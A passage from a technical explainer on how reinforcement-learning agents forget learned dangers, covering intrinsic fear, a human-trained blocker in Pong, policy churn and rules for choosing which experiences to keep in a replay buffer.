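With intrinsic fear, the Q-network can still forget dangers, because the penalty, like any other, reaches it only through sampled transitions. But when drifting Q-values lead the agent back towards the edge, it enters the danger zone before it fails. Every step into the zone carries a penalty, so the agent can relearn the danger from near misses.

This takes time. On the hill, random shoves push the player in and out of the zone's lower margin, producing plenty of near misses. But an agent that heads straight for the edge crosses a five-step zone in five steps. With DQN's usual buffer of a million transitions, a new transition is first replayed after 125,000 steps on average, so the agent would fail long before the warnings had any effect. This is another reason for a wide radius.

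The relearning also depends on the danger model staying accurate, but the paper's text and pseudocode differ on when the agent adds states to the two lists. According to the text, it does so only after a catastrophe, so both lists stop changing once the failures stop. In Adventure Seeker, the model's danger examples would then come from at most 14 falls, or about 70 states. The model would be unlikely to forget these, but it would learn nothing about any new part of the world that the agent entered. It might classify a harmless place there as dangerous, and safe experience in that place would not correct the error.

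In the pseudocode, the agent adds states to its safe list at every step that does not end in a catastrophe. That would correct false alarms, because a state counts as safe once enough uneventful steps have followed it. But as written, each update adds all the earlier states of the episode again, so after 10,000 steps without a fall, the list would hold about 50 million entries, mostly duplicates. The actual program presumably added each state once.

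Even with that repair, the safe list changes as the agent does. A cautious agent fills it with states far from any danger, so borderline states it once passed through safely make up a shrinking share, while the danger list stays the same. Borderline states therefore get higher danger ratings over time, and the zone the agent avoids can spread. This errs on the side of safety, but it may cut the agent off from useful parts of the environment. Finding out which of these effects matters in practice would take a long run after the last failure, with regular checks of the danger model on a fixed set of states.

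### Dangers the agent has not met

Because the danger list starts out empty, the agent must experience each kind of catastrophe before it can learn to fear it. The detector must also recognise the catastrophe when it happens. A fall or a lost life is easy to recognise, but if damage comes to light only weeks later, the states that led up to it would stay in the safe list. Lipton and colleagues add that the method may fail if a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because there is then no danger zone to learn.

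Several later methods get their danger signal from sources other than the agent's own failures. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward signal on measurements of people's pulse, which reflect the body's "fight or flight" response to situations such as driving fast around a bend. *Meta-learned Instincts* gradually reduces safety violations during a preliminary phase of training, so the agent can then adapt to a new task safely. The failures still happen, but earlier and where they may do less harm. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, an engineer specifies which states count as violations, and the agent uses a learned model of its environment to look up to ten steps ahead. This method achieved competitive rewards with fewer violations on several simulated robot tasks.

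In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained a danger model on examples of failure that they supplied. Their agent walks along a simulated pavement towards a goal, and stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty. The examples were 38 short sequences of moves towards the road, alongside 38 of moves elsewhere. The agent receives a penalty when its own recent moves resemble the dangerous sequences closely enough. With a medium similarity threshold, episodes lasted an average of 135 steps out of a maximum of 150, compared with 115 without the danger model. With a very strict threshold, they lasted only 108.

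The survivors hardly ever reached the goal. Their average reward from the task was about 0.001, compared with 0.77 for a method that can use a known good policy. The experiment shows that a few examples can teach an agent to avoid a danger it has never met, but not that the agent can do anything useful while avoiding it.

An earlier version of the danger signal, which judged single images, was harmful. Its penalty never dropped to zero and averaged about half a point per step, so the agent did best by ending the episode as soon as possible, and average episode length fell to 61 steps. Intrinsic fear has the same weakness in principle, because the agent is penalised for every step it spends in the danger zone. For a player at 0.99 on the hill, with F equal to 1 throughout the zone and a discount factor of 0.99, walking out brings about 160 points in penalties and future rewards worth about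 90, a net loss of 70, while jumping off loses 40. The agents in Adventure Seeker did stop falling, so either the danger model's outputs were lower than 1 or the agents rarely got that close to the edge.

### Handing over control when fear is high

A penalty works only after the agent has trained on it. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the danger signal while the agent is acting. In its system, SAGE, a group of networks predicts what will happen over the next few steps. The fear signal combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the networks' uncertainty. When the signal exceeds a threshold, an expert briefly takes over the driving, and the agent later learns to imitate the expert. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy.

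Hu and colleagues also replaced the fixed λ with one that rises automatically when average fear is above a target and falls when it is below. When dangers are rare, long safe stretches keep average fear low and drive the penalty towards zero. The threshold for calling in the expert also rises as the surroundings become familiar. Both safeguards are therefore weakest after a long period without trouble, when an agent is most likely to have forgotten a danger.

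In one experiment, simulated cars drove one route for 1,000 episodes and a different one for the next 500. One fear-based agent, built on a 2023 method, used learned danger predictions but had no expert. After the switch, it completed fewer trips and had more collisions and red-light violations, so its learned fear did not transfer well to the new route. SAGE's performance dropped much less and recovered faster, but it had a considerable advantage because its expert on the second route was a policy already trained there.

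On 100 held-out traffic scenarios, altered so that other cars behaved dangerously, SAGE collided in 13.2% of cases, compared with 29.0% for the 2023 method and 43.8% for an agent without a fear signal. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or when a situation is very unusual. In the route experiment, the cars never went back to the first route, so it is unknown whether they still remembered the dangers there.

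## Pong: testing whether forgetting is the cause

Switching off an agent's learning is one way to test whether continued learning brings back old failures. William Saunders and three colleagues did this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with an agent that had mastered Pong. The agent learned from fresh rollouts and had no replay buffer.

### A forbidden strip of the screen

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Saunders and colleagues counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle got close to the bottom of the screen. Ordinary Pong has no penalty for going there, and low balls give the player a reason to do so. The agent can always avoid a catastrophe by moving up at the last moment, whereas losing a point often results from a mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

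The agent used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a 2016 method in which several copies of an agent play at once and train one shared network. For each state, the network outputs a probability π(a|s) for every action and an estimate of the return. The agent draws its action at random according to those probabilities. After every 20 steps it updates the weights and discards the data:

θ ← θ + α A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s; θ)

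The advantage A is the return minus the estimate. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely.

This rule directly corrects only the actions that the agent takes. At the edge of the zone, an agent that moves in with probability 0.3 receives the penalty on about one visit in three, while an agent that moves in with probability one in a billion almost never receives it.

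Saunders and colleagues first trained an agent with penalties alone. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and stopped each move into the zone. After that, the agent could enter it but received a penalty each time. The penalty exceeded the agent's best return by 46 points, in a game where the highest possible score is 21, so no later gain could make a visit worthwhile.

An agent without oversight entered the zone more than 10,000 times. The penalty-only agent's total was still below 100 after about 16 million frames but kept rising. The failure rate settled at a low level and did not appear to be falling toward zero.

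### Learning on, learning off

An agent that draws its actions at random will occasionally make a bad move even if it has forgotten nothing. To separate this from forgetting, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent tried to move into the zone when a blocker intercepted and penalised such moves. They ran the agent with learning on and with the learning rate set to zero. In each case, it either drew its actions at random as usual or always took the most probable one. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

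| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, according to the policy | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The ordinary agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. With learning turned off, the rate fell to about once in 333. Removing the randomness from the agent's action choices while it kept learning raised the rate to about once in 13. Random action choice therefore cannot be the main cause, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that the results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting.

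They do not explain why the deterministic agent did worse, but the update rule points to a possible reason. An agent that picks its moves at random from its policy sometimes tries the bad move while that move's probability is still fairly low, and each penalty lowers the probability again. A deterministic agent is not penalized for the bad move until it has become the most probable one. The agent then makes that move every time it reaches the state, until an update makes another move more probable. The rule is also designed for agents that draw their actions from their own policy, so removing the randomness may have disturbed learning in other ways.

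These rates are based on few lapses. The paper does not give the number of episodes, but for rare events, dividing a rate by its standard error and squaring the result gives roughly the number of separate lapses observed. This is about 9 for the ordinary agent, 9 for the frozen random agent and 22 for the deterministic agent that kept learning. The difference between learning and not learning is 0.009 with random actions, or about 2.2 standard errors, and 0.079 with deterministic actions, or more than 4.5 standard errors.

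A count of zero always gives a standard error of zero, even after a handful of episodes, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. After n independent episodes without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.01 for 300 episodes. Atari games are also nearly deterministic, so a frozen agent that always takes its most probable action may repeatedly play almost the same game and encounter few of the situations in which it might fail.

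### Which policy did they freeze?

Saunders and colleagues also examined the probability that the policy network assigned to the catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered Pong, this probability kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

The network computes a score z for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to e^z. For the bad move's probability to go from one in a billion to 0.3, its score has to rise by about 20 relative to the other actions, which is a very large change. At times the network ruled out the bad move almost completely, which is evidence against the idea that it was too crude to represent the edge of the zone. But the paper does not specify how quickly the probability changed, or whether all the measurements came from the same state.

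Because of these swings, the result of the frozen test depends on when learning stopped. Setting the learning rate to zero preserves whatever policy the agent has at that moment. An agent frozen when the probability is one in a billion is safe from then on, while one frozen at 0.3 keeps trying to enter the zone. The paper does not report how that moment was chosen.

The two rates are also hard to compare because an agent passes through many policies as it learns, and its long-run failure rate is roughly the average of theirs. Freezing the random-action agent at many random moments and averaging the results should therefore give about 0.012 again, whatever the cause of the failures. The lower rate of 0.003 probably comes from a snapshot that was safer than average. It is still useful evidence, because if the agent had such a policy and later did worse, learning had damaged a skill it already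 had.

The spread of failure rates across snapshots would be more informative than their average. If the agent forgets and relearns to avoid the zone, most snapshots should be nearly perfect and a few very dangerous. If it never fully learned to avoid the zone, all snapshots should fail at similar rates. The rates range from one in a billion to 0.3, which fits forgetting and relearning much better.

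Even a complete set of snapshots would not show why learning damages the skill. The cause could be a lack of recent penalties in the data, or updates so noisy that they would disturb the policy even if the data included those penalties. Adding recorded penalties to every update would help distinguish between these causes, but the Pong experiments did not include this test.

### How an update elsewhere can change an action

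For Q-networks, Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formula for what an update does to a state outside the training batch. If the agent trains on action a in state s, the value of another pair (s̄, ā) changes by approximately

α [∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)] δ

where δ is the error that the update corrects. The product in brackets measures how far the two values depend on the same weights. In a table it is zero for any two different entries.

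In the warehouse example, the robot's first update on a yellow line in the hall has an error of 12, because the estimate is −11 and the target is 1. The two values share one weight, so the product is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of going forward at the dock edge rises by 1.2, from −10 to −8.8, even though the robot is nowhere near the dock.

Tang and Berseth call such changes churn, a term from *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* by Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022). That paper measured how often a single update changes the action that an agent ranks highest. Across 15 Atari games, this happened in about 9% of states for Double DQN, a variant of the DQN, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Most practitioners expected much slower change. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of the DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change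 the top action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal.

An agent can play well despite this because many of the changes are harmless. In some states, the choice of action makes no difference. Churn was also lower when the best action had a larger lead over the second best. A heavily penalised move should start far behind the best action, so one update would rarely make it the agent's top choice.

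But Schaul and colleagues measured churn in states from the replay buffer, where further training can reverse a bad change. Once a danger state has left the data, small changes can add up without this correction. The researchers' main results are also for agents that learn Q-values. They had only one preliminary result for agents that, like A3C, learn a policy alongside a value estimate, and it suggested that churn is high there too.

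To find the cause of churn, they trained on a fixed distribution of data, and churn stayed high. It also stayed high when they replaced the network's moving targets with the returns the agent had actually received, but it fell sharply when they limited learning to a linear function. They concluded that churn needs both a network in which any update can affect every state and a noisy learning process. Churn therefore does not depend on the danger disappearing from the data. On this account, noisy updates change the policy, and when the danger disappears, the agent lacks the data that would have corrected those changes.

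More recent work describes the same mechanism in agents that learn a policy directly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of a corridor that ends in a staircase. In the corridor, the action "descend" is useless, so each update there lowers its score. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways, the score also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. For policies whose scores are a linear function of shared features, they prove that

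π(descend | staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of all the downward pushes so far. In trained networks, they found correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between the features of visited and unvisited states.

Unlike their agent, which loses a good action, the Pong agent returns to a bad one. In Pong, moving down is often the right way to meet a low ball, so updates during ordinary play can also raise the score of "down" at the edge of the zone. The theorem does not cover this case, but the shared features work the same way whether an update raises or lowers a score.

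### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises the network for changing its outputs on those states. They tested it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-learning method that limits how far an update can change an action's probability. The limit applies only to states in the training batch, and they found clear churn, or unintended changes in output, on other states. CHAIN reduced the churn and usually raised scores. With networks four times the usual width, it raised the average score of a simulated four-legged walker from 3,014 to 4,917.

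CHAIN's penalty draws its second batch from the same data as the first, so once a danger has left those data, the penalty protects only other states. The penalty also compares the network with its previous version, so the network can still drift slowly. Drawing the second batch from a store of danger states would fix the first problem, but Tang and Berseth did not try this.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 24 environments in which the task keeps changing. Churn grew as the agents lost their ability to learn, and reducing it improved performance in most of the environments. The study scored each agent only on its current task, so it did not test whether the agent still remembered the earlier ones. Other recent proposals change the network or the training schedule. *Mitigating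 Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* adds a fixed pathway alongside the one that learns, and *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) sets the batch size according to how fast the policy's actions change.

Suppressing churn can also hurt learning. Schaul and colleagues found that Double DQN often learned well without deliberate random actions, because the policy's constant changes provided enough exploration. When they removed both the random actions and most of the churn in the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

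*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) approaches the problem through data collection. A new policy may often visit states that the old one rarely reached, where the value estimates are least reliable. The usual safeguard is to change the policy only slightly at each update. At a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing improvement would require changing the policy by less than a quarter of a percentage point in every state, whereas one modern method allows changes of up to 46 points.

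Small changes do not correct every wrong estimate. If the estimated value of a harmless place becomes too low, the agent stays away and gathers no experience that would correct it, so the error can last indefinitely. By contrast, an agent that forgets a danger, as in Pong, eventually runs into it and relearns.

Sandhu and Parr keep the main policy fixed until the value estimates have settled, while a second policy explores where the main policy's next version is likely to go. Their method matched or outperformed existing ones on Atari games and simulated robots. With a real hazard, however, the second policy would have to enter the danger to reveal errors in the estimates.

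### A blocker that stays in place

Saunders and colleagues prevented the catastrophes without trying to stop the forgetting. Their method, human intervention reinforcement learning, has three stages:

1. A person watches a new agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, the person substitutes a safe action and gives the agent a penalty. The system records every state and action, along with whether the person stepped in.
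2. The game pauses while a separate network, the blocker, learns to predict the person's decisions from the screen image and the proposed action.
3. The blocker takes over from the person, and the agent goes on learning at full speed.

Saunders and colleagues set the blocker's threshold for stepping in very low to make missed catastrophes as rare as possible, which led to false alarms. They could then raise the threshold until the agent could learn the game. In Pong, the blocker replaced a dangerous move with "up". In Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers, it kept the agent's chosen movement but removed the shot.

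The blocker does not learn during the third stage, so it cannot forget. It also acts before the catastrophe, whereas the penalty from a danger model such as intrinsic fear works only through the agent's later training. Each time the agent forgets and tries the bad move again, the blocker stops it and the agent receives a penalty, which reminds it of the danger without any harm being done. These relapses continue at a rate of 0.012 attempts per episode.

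The agents with a blocker caused no catastrophes in Pong or *Space Invaders*, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without oversight. They also learned faster and scored higher than the penalty-only agents. The *Space Invaders* comparison is not evidence of forgetting, because that agent's training capped every reward and penalty at 1 point, and a penalty that small may not have outweighed the points gained by shooting.

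The Pong blocker was a very small network, but it also worked for agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by a Double DQN, by A3C agents with different designs, and by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone.

In *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the blocker cut deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. An earlier version had failed late in training, when the agent found a way of dying that the blocker did not recognise.

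In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said the agent should eventually learn to avoid the blocked actions and then be safe to deploy. The Pong results support this only for an agent that stops learning when it is deployed, and even then it matters which snapshot is deployed. An agent that keeps learning needs the blocker for as long as it learns.

### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a person must spend watching as

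C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The cost was this low because a new agent tries the bad move often. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Had the person started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

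0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds

or about 110 days without a break. A careful agent therefore produces too few examples to train a blocker cheaply, just as it produces too few to maintain its own memory of the danger.

The agent also stopped producing some of the examples needed in *Space Invaders*. It starts on the left, and once the person had stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never shot the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

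Handing over to the blocker still saved a lot of work. According to the 2018 version of *Trial without Error*, a person labelled about 40,000 frames of *Space Invaders* in 4 hours, and would have needed 125 hours to oversee all 5 million frames of training. At that rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours, so the estimate presumably counts one decision for every four frames, since this agent repeats each action for four frames.

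The saving disappears when some dangers appear only late in training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with ledges in many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all, and watching it would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, which would lower ρ, or calling the person back only when the agent nears unfamiliar situations. The second option requires a detector that never classifies a new danger as familiar.

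## Pendulum and steel ball: which experiences to keep in a full buffer

The Pong agent discarded its data after every update. An agent with an ordinary replay buffer keeps its data until the buffer is full, then overwrites the oldest entries. A group at Delft University of Technology used small control tasks to test other rules for choosing what to overwrite. Its first paper on the subject, *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (2015), reported that learning can fail when the stored experiences are too alike, and that negative experiences far from good behaviour are particularly important. A later paper, *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018), described an agent losing a skill in a task so small that the agent's whole policy fits on one three-dimensional plot.

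### A pendulum with two ways up

A pendulum hangs from a motor that is too weak to lift it directly. The agent has to swing it to one side to build momentum, swing it up the other side and then balance it upright. The reward is highest when the pendulum stands still at the top. Swinging up clockwise is as good as swinging up anticlockwise.

The agent learns with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method for actions that vary continuously, such as the voltage on a motor. DDPG trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the Q-function. It adjusts the actor to produce actions with higher estimated Q-values. If those estimates are wrong in some region of states, the actor can learn the wrong actions there.

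An episode lasts four seconds and produces 200 transitions, so a first-in-first-out buffer of 10,000 transitions holds the latest 50 episodes. The agent explores by adding a random signal to the actor's output. Because exploration wears out real robots, de Bruin and colleagues reduced this signal to a tenth of its original strength by episode 500 and kept it there.

In one run, the policy at episode 100 could swing the pendulum up in both directions, though it favoured one. The agent kept using that direction as exploration decreased, and the buffer filled with similar swings. By episode 390 the policy had refined the swing in that direction but could no longer perform the other. The favoured direction then switched several times in quick succession, and by episode 507 the policy could no longer balance the pendulum.

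The agent's preference can switch because both directions earn the same reward. After a switch, the actor relies on the critic's values for states on which the critic has not trained for a long time. The new swing also replaces the old one in the buffer within 50 episodes, so the training data change abruptly. Before the switch, forgetting the second swing does not affect the agent's score. Forgetting a danger likewise does not affect the score until the agent comes near that danger again.

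This is more direct evidence of forgetting than the failure counts from Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, because the plots show that the agent had the skill at episode 100 and lacked it at episode 390. De Bruin and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, but average performance over repeated runs also declined as exploration decreased.

Another agent kept all its experience, up to 400,000 transitions, and sampled the transitions with the largest errors most often. It found a near-optimal policy very reliably. Because it differed from the first agent in both what it kept and how it sampled, further runs tested the two changes separately. A buffer of only 10,000 transitions, chosen at random from the whole history, worked as well as keeping everything, while sampling by error mainly made learning faster. On the pendulum, the improvement therefore came mainly from what the buffer kept.

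### Adding experience the agent never had

If narrow data caused the breakdown, adding variety should prevent it. De Bruin and colleagues tested this by altering a fraction of the transitions before the agent stored them. They replaced either the state or the action with a random one, then used the simulator to compute the correct next state and reward. They varied the fraction from none to all and tested buffers of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 transitions.

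On the pendulum, altering some of the transitions to make either the states or the actions more varied made learning much more stable, especially with small buffers. The learning method and the networks stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that a lack of varied data caused the instability. The test is close to the experiment missing for Adventure Seeker, in which training batches would always include falls. If a tenth of a 10,000-transition buffer were random positions on that hill, about 30 of them would lie in the last 0.03 before the edge, however cautious the player became.

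Outside a simulator, an agent can get such variety only by keeping old experience, which might be out of date. De Bruin and colleagues therefore also left most of the altered transitions in the buffer for a long time instead of replacing them with fresh ones. Their age did no visible harm on the steel-ball task, and on the pendulum it did harm only when the variety consisted of random actions in states that an older policy had visited.

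The benefit also depends on the learning method. When de Bruin and colleagues repeated the pendulum experiment with a DQN, more uniform data seemed to worsen its performance. They suggest that a DQN does not need accurate values for every action, as long as the best action has the highest value, so the extra data may use up capacity on accuracy it does not need. The Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole experiments used DQNs, so the pendulum result does not prove that varied data would have prevented the failures there.

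### Why the steel ball reverses the ranking

In the other task, four electromagnets under a track pull a steel ball to a fixed target position. The small buffer of recent experience did best here, even though the task looks as simple as the pendulum, with just a position and a velocity to describe the ball. Keeping all experiences and sampling them by error clearly limited the final performance.

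De Bruin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well knowledge carries over from one state to another. The pendulum is symmetrical, so much of what a network learns about swinging one way applies to the other. A magnet's pull changes sharply with the ball's position, so the same currents have very different effects a short distance away. The networks have to be very accurate along the path the ball actually takes, which is harder when they must also fit every state from early exploration.

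The results with synthetic transitions support this account. Random states made the steel-ball agent significantly worse, while a carefully chosen share of random actions helped slightly. The force is proportional to the action (the squared current in each magnet), so what the agent learns about one action carries over to other actions with the ball in the same position.

A shortage of network capacity is only part of the reason. An actor with 122,704 weights learned more from the full history than the standard actor with 2,904, but both did better when they trained on recent experience alone.

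*Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, an earlier study by the same group (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2016), seems to contradict this. Its steel-ball agents did best when half of their stored experience was random. But that buffer held only the latest 10 episodes, and exploration kept shrinking. From about episode 1,500, the agent that had only recent experience got worse even at the task it was training on. In the 2018 experiments, the larger buffer and the minimum level of exploration probably supplied enough variety already. The ranking changed again when the 2018 agents made 200 decisions per second instead of 50. Keeping only recent experience then gave the worst result on the steel ball, and keeping everything worked well.

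The steel ball illustrates a real drawback of remembering, but its score is a poor measure of how well an agent avoids rare dangers. The penalty for hitting the end of the track is one extra point, while the ball loses 3.5 points on every step it spends at its starting position. An agent could therefore forget all about the ends of the track and lose almost no points.

### Drawing the most surprising experiences

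The method that de Bruin and colleagues used to draw by error comes from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. It leaves the contents of the buffer alone and changes how often the agent draws each transition. The measure is the size of the error δ, the gap between the target and the current Q-value when the agent last trained on that transition. In the rank-based version, the agent sorts all N transitions from the largest error to the smallest and draws transition i with probability

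P(i) = (1 / rank(i))^α / Σₖ (1 / rank(k))^α

With α = 0, every transition is equally likely. Schaul and colleagues settled on α = 0.7. For a buffer of 1,000,000, the sum in the denominator is then about 207.5, which gives these frequencies:

| Rank by error | How often the agent draws it, compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 times as often |
| 1,000 | 38 times |
| 10,000 | 7.6 times |
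| 182,000 | Equally often |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 times |

Prioritized replay gives each new transition the highest priority, so the agent trains on a new fall far sooner than it would under uniform sampling, where the average wait is 125,000 steps. On Atari, a DQN with prioritized replay beat one with uniform sampling in 41 of 49 games.

Old dangers can be neglected because the agent recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. Suppose the agent has learned 100 dangerous transitions so well that they rank last. Later training shifts the weights and makes the values for those states wrong. The true errors are now large, but the recorded errors are still small, so forgetting does not raise the transitions' priority. At eight draws per step, as in DQN, the agent replays one of the 100 about every 4,100 steps, compared with every 1,250 steps under uniform sampling.

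Once the agent draws one of them, its new error moves it up the ranking, and the agent then replays it often. The other 99 stay at the bottom until the agent draws them too. The method is therefore slow to detect forgetting but quick to repair it. With a single stored fall, the average wait is about 411,000 steps, and there is a 9% chance that the agent overwrites the fall without drawing it again.

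The ranking also reflects how bad an outcome is only through the error. In the Atari experiments, Schaul and colleagues limited rewards and errors to between −1 and 1, so a disaster could not outrank a minor surprise just because its outcome was worse.

**Importance weights.** An agent that replays falls more often than they happen overestimates the risk, as in the earlier calculation for the hill. To correct for this, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by

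wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

With β = 1, the correction is complete. The agent draws the top-ranked transition 4,800 times as often, but each of those updates counts 1/4,800 as much. The method also rescales all the weights so that none exceeds 1. Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.5 for the rank-based version and raise it to 1 by the end of training. At that point, a danger has no more total influence than it would under uniform sampling. If it makes up one transition in 100,000, it has a hundred-thousandth of the influence, spread over more and smaller updates.

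A designer may want an agent to overestimate risk. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) showed that sampling old experience with a suitable bias can produce a safe policy. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) describes a class of problems in which the critical transitions are rare compared with the length of training. Plain Q-learning does not reach the best policy on these problems, but it does if the agent replays its experience after it has finished acting. Both results are for agents that learn with tables, which do not forget as networks do, and the second assumes a buffer that never discards anything.

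Once the agent overwrites a transition in a limited buffer, no sampling method can recover it. This may be one reason why sampling catastrophes more often did not help the DQN in the intrinsic-fear experiments. Schaul and colleagues tried to improve only the sampling and took the buffer's contents as given.

### Rules for what to overwrite

The agent could use the same measure of surprise to decide what to keep, overwriting the transitions with the smallest errors. For a danger, this can be worse than a low rank in a large buffer. Once the agent has learned to predict a fall, the fall's error is small and the agent deletes the record of it. If the prediction later gets worse, the agent no longer has the experience it needs to correct it. De Bruin and colleagues gave this explanation in 2016 for why a steel-ball agent that kept the transitions with the largest errors did worse than one that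 kept the latest transitions.

The rule does better on simulated robot tasks without noise and with constant exploration. The 2018 study tested six such tasks and found that the rule gave the best peak performance or came close. When the sensors are noisy, however, a large error may just mean a bad reading. One agent used error to choose both which transitions to keep and which to draw for training. The position readings it trained on had about 17% more noise than those of an agent that kept transitions by strength of exploration and drew them at random.

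Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, compared four rules directly. Their simulated car had to get through five types of road junction, learning one type after another with 10,000 training experiences on each. At every moment it chose to go or to wait, and a trial succeeded if the car crossed without a collision before time ran out. With a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000, the car forgot earlier junctions. Isele and Cosgun then added a long-term store beside the recent one and filled it in four ways:

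- **Surprise** keeps the transitions with the largest errors.
- **Reward** keeps those with the largest return, positive or negative.
- **Distribution matching** gives every transition a random number when it arrives and keeps those with the highest numbers.
- **Coverage** overwrites transitions that have many close neighbours in the store, which leaves the contents spread out.

The car still forgot under the surprise and reward rules but not under distribution matching or coverage, which performed nearly as well as an unlimited buffer. Isele and Cosgun point out that surprising transitions are the ones the network has not yet learned, so they are a poor record of what it has learned. These results come from three runs per rule. Surprise worked fairly well, though, when Isele and Cosgun applied the rules to recognising handwritten digits.

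The reward rule, which ranks transitions by the size of their return, can discard disasters first. In Adventure Seeker, a fall merely ends the rewards, so the last step before it has a return of about 1, while a safe step has a return of about 90. The same problem arises in Cart-Pole, where, with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a failure would have to exceed about 100 before the rule ranked it above an ordinary safe step.

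Coverage is the most promising of the four rules for rare dangers, because it favours outliers. To test this, Isele and Cosgun trained the car for 2,000 steps on right turns and then for 25,000 on a six-lane crossing. Distribution matching would fill about 7% of its buffer with right turns. Coverage kept more of them, and the car remained better at turning right. But coverage relies on a measure of distance between experiences, and Isele and Cosgun blamed a poor measure for its weaker results on the digits. In the warehouse example, the yellow line at the dock edge looks much like the yellow lines around the parking bays. If distance were based on appearance, experiences at the dock edge would be treated as more parking-bay experiences and overwritten.

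De Bruin and colleagues also proposed a rule that keeps the transitions in which the agent's action included the strongest random signal. This preserves early exploration without depending on the network's changing errors. The rule would keep a fall that followed a large random change to the action, but not one caused by the policy's own choice of action.

### A fair sample of the past

Distribution matching is a form of reservoir sampling. After t transitions, a buffer with room for B of them contains each one with probability B/t, regardless of when it arrived. The agent does not need to know how long training will last.

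*Experience replay for continual learning* tested how small such a store can be. Its agent, CLEAR, trains on equal amounts of new and stored experience. It learned three tasks by cycling through them repeatedly over 900 million frames. Stores of 450 million (the standard size), 50 million and 5 million frames gave nearly the same results. On the task with the highest scores, the average reward over training was 31.4 with the standard store, 30.3 with the smallest and 18.0 without replay. The agent did forget some of what it had learned with the smallest store, possibly because the network trained too often on the same few examples.

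Each of those tasks supplied a third of the experience, so even the smallest store held well over a million frames from each. A danger that appears in one frame in 100,000 would take up about 50 frames in that store and 4,500 in the largest. The experiment shows that a small random sample can preserve performance on a common task, but it does not test this for a rare event.

Along with each transition, CLEAR stores the probabilities that the old policy gave to each action, and it penalises the current policy for moving away from them. This reduces forgetting of good behaviour. But a stored failure usually comes from a policy that still gave the fatal action a substantial probability, so the penalty pushes the agent back towards that action. The net effect may be harmless, because the penalty has a small weight and the recorded loss of reward pushes the agent away from the action. A designer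 could avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to records made after the agent learned to avoid the danger.

### Compressing old experience

Reservoir sampling did much worse in a more recent comparison. In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a DQN-style agent could do as well with far fewer stored transitions as with a buffer of a million. They found that thinning out the buffer damages the learning targets.

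The target for a transition from s to s′ includes the agent's own estimate of the value of s′. An ordinary buffer usually also stores the transition that starts at s′, so training keeps correcting that estimate. A thinned buffer usually lacks that transition, so the estimate drifts as the rest of the network changes, and the error passes back to s. Panahi and colleagues call such a target unanchored. In a game about steering a ball around obstacles, a network trained on every tenth transition developed ever larger errors, while one trained on the full data learned the correct values.

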